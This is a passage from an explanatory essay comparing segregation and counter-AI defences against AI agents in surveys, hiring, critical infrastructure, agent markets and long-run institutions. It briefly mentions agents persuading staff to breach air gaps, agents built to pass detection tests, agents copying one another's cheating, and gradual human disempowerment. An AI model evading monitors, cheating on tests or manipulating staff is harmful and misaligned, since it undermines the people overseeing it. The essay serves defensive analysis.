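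Colleagues who already know each other have a simpler option. Someone who gets an unusual payment request on a video call can hang up and call the colleague back on a number they already have. This works even if the video is a perfect fake, unless the attacker also controls the colleague's phone.

### Critical systems

The strongest form of segregation is to leave a system unconnected, which engineers call an air gap. Suppose a water plant's pumps run on a network with no link to the internet or to the company's office computers. Agents elsewhere can't send the pumps commands or exploit the network's unrepaired flaws, however many agents there are. Nobody has to detect the agents or decide whether they are hostile.

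An air gap blocks only network routes, and staff still bring in software updates, replacement parts and laptops. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control network was isolated from the internet. Investigators believe it got in on a removable drive. A capable agent could also try to persuade an employee to carry something in or change a setting, so an air gap becomes weaker as agents get better at persuasion, even though better hacking alone may not weaken it.

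Isolation also has serious drawbacks for the plant. Engineers can't diagnose a fault from home, and repairs for newly found flaws arrive late because someone has to carry them in. The delay matters little while the plant stays disconnected, but if someone connects it for convenience, an attacker may find years of unrepaired flaws.

A data diode recovers part of what the plant loses. It is a link built to carry data in only one direction, for example with a transmitter at one end of a fiber-optic cable and only a receiver at the other. The pumps can send out temperature and pressure readings, which defensive AI can examine for signs of trouble. Nothing can come back through the link, so the AI can't shut off a failing pump and has to alert a person at the plant.

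Isolation is hardest to maintain when agents are useful. If an AI controller could cut the plant's electricity bill by a fifth, the managers would have a reason to connect the plant to it. They could run the controller inside the isolated network to keep outsiders away, but the plant would still be exposed to the controller's mistakes. Developers can isolate their agents instead of the plant, as Anthropic did with its internal evaluations, but that doesn't protect the plant from other developers' agents.

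Many systems can't be isolated this way. A hospital has to exchange records with other hospitals, and a payment network is useless without connections. These systems need repairs, monitoring and narrow connections, with physical separation for the few functions that can work alone.

### Markets for agents

Markets present a similar problem, since an agent that can't trade with anyone has no economic use. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The sandbox's permeability is how freely effects pass between it and the human economy.

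At one extreme, agents take part in ordinary markets, which is where Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead. Trouble among the agents can then spread to everyone. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden stock market collapse. At the other extreme is a sandbox that lets nothing in or out, which they call "useless". They want designers to choose a point in between, instead of letting permeability emerge by accident.

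One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose companies have put $50 million into agent credits, and the exchange lets at most $1 million leave each day. If the agents' market collapses overnight, panicked selling can't move the whole sum into other markets by morning. But the companies still lose their $50 million if the credits become worthless.

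Inside the sandbox, the proposed oversight is a form of counter-AI. AI overseers watch transactions as they happen and flag signs of fraud or wider instability. Automated systems can then freeze an account or transaction while they collect information, and human experts handle only the hardest cases. If agents trigger a million flags a day and people can review 500, for example, the automated tiers have to settle the other 99.95%. The overseers would also need to avoid the shared failures that Vaid found when agents copied one another's cheating.

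Personhood checks have a narrower role here than on a human-only forum. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user's agents the same starting budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time, so that rich users can't outbid everyone else. A user with 10 fake identities would get 10 budgets. Proof of personhood prevents this while still letting agents do the bidding. Tomašev and colleagues call proof of personhood a "carefully controlled point of permeability" because it connects an account in the sandbox to a real person outside. Equal budgets still don't make the contest equal, since a more capable agent may spend the same budget better.

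Nobody controls permeability alone, because if one exchange limits withdrawals, traders can move to another that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem and recommend supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university campus's energy use. Their design is plausible but still a proposal, and the hardest part may be persuading people to trade inside the sandbox when an open market pays better.

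### Can human-only institutions survive competition?

Most defenses are based on the assumption that agents are unwelcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if institutions welcome AI agents for doing the work better than people do.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence that they rarely notice, in addition to the explicit control they have through elections and consumer choice. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. States face similar pressure from their rivals. Decision-makers who keep relying on people eventually lose their place to those who don't, even if nobody wants the overall result.

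Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies needs productive citizens less, much as some oil-rich states depend little on taxpayers. AI companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people permanently unable to influence the systems they live under.

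Counter-AI offers little protection against this, because there may be no attack to detect. An agent that runs a warehouse well and obeys its owner would pass every filter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests, similar to the loyal assistants Buterin wants. But they say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions isn't enough, because an economy can drift away from what people want even while each system does its job.

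Segregation would mean reserving some decisions or jobs for people. Without legal protection, a human-only institution's prospects depend partly on whether it has to compete on output. Suppose two firms start out equal and reinvest their profits. The firm run by AI grows 10% a year, while the human-only firm grows 5%. After 20 years, the human-only firm is more than two and a half times its original size, but its share of their combined business has fallen from 50% to 28%, and it has lost much of its influence. If customers will pay only the AI firm's lower prices, the human-only firm may not survive.

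A law could protect the human-only firm, but Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value a limit gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopts strict limits on its own may also fall behind one that doesn't, so they think success will depend on international coordination.

The best reply is that people value some activities because other people do them. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, but people still play in and watch human tournaments. In Axios' *Revenge of the meat bags* (2025), the writer Robin Sloan advises creators to keep things offline, and he publishes some of his thoughts only on paper. Hacker News needs only enough people who would rather talk to one another, even if machines can produce more comments.

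This protects institutions that people value for their human members, but it hardly applies to warehouses or armies. It also depends on buyers having money. If AI replaced most paid work and nothing replaced the lost wages, people might still prefer a human music teacher but be unable to pay for one. Buyers would also need a way to know that a person had done the work, which brings back the problems of detection and delegation.

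The law already reserves some roles for people, including voters, jurors and members of parliament. Such rules can therefore last, but this is little evidence that institutions can stay human-only without legal rules. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a role can remain human in name only. A member of parliament might cast every vote while relying on AI to write the bills, explain them and recommend how to vote. A rule about who holds the office doesn't guarantee that a person is doing the thinking, just as a valid credential doesn't show who wrote a comment.

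Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, although people who see themselves losing influence are likely to organize, resist and change course. In his history of weapons technology, he argues that inventions create possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But protective laws would still be needed, even if resistance makes them more likely. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance, but they worry that it will weaken as companies and states come to need people less.

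Proposals for protected spaces already exist. The reforms suggested after a survey of 386 experts by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) include "human-only zones" at work. *A Case for Digital National Parks* (Pellon, 2025) describes online spaces that AI agents would be unable to enter. The comparison is apt, since national parks generally depend on laws that keep out profitable development.

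Small human-only institutions could probably last without a law or treaty if their members want human company and can pay for it. Human-only institutions that compete on price, speed or military strength probably couldn't, and a national law might only delay the pressure on them to use AI unless other countries adopted similar limits.

### The settings compared

| Setting | Strategy | What protects | What fails | Evidence |
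|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online surveys | Segregation | ID-checked panels; face-to-face interviews | Verified people can use AI or sell accounts | Zhang and colleagues: 6% failed tests on Prolific, 41% on MTurk |
| Online surveys | Counter-AI | Several tests that attackers haven't seen | An agent built with knowledge of the tests | Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Rilla and colleagues |
| Hiring and video calls | Segregation | Meeting finalists; calling colleagues back on a known number | A genuine hire can hand over the work | Convictions document the fraud, but don't test the remedy |
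| Hiring and video calls | Counter-AI | Deepfake detection as a first check | A real face with a stolen name; better fakes | Reasoning from error rates and the limit on detectors |
| Critical systems | Segregation | No network route for remote commands | Removable drives, persuaded staff, late repairs | Stuxnet |
| Critical systems | Counter-AI | Repairs and monitoring | Flaws that nobody repairs in time | Anthropic's count: about 12% of reported flaws repaired |
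| Agent markets | Segregation | A separate currency with supervised exchange | Full isolation is useless; traders can go elsewhere | Untested proposal by Tomašev and colleagues |
| Agent markets | Counter-AI | AI overseers that can freeze transactions | Shared mistakes; too few human reviewers | The same proposal; Vaid's experiments on cheating |
| Institutions in the long run | Segregation | Demand for human work; law and treaty | Competition; roles that are human in name only | Argument by Kulveit and colleagues, disputed by Jedlička |
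| Institutions in the long run | Counter-AI | AI delegates that represent people | There may be no attack to detect | Argument only |
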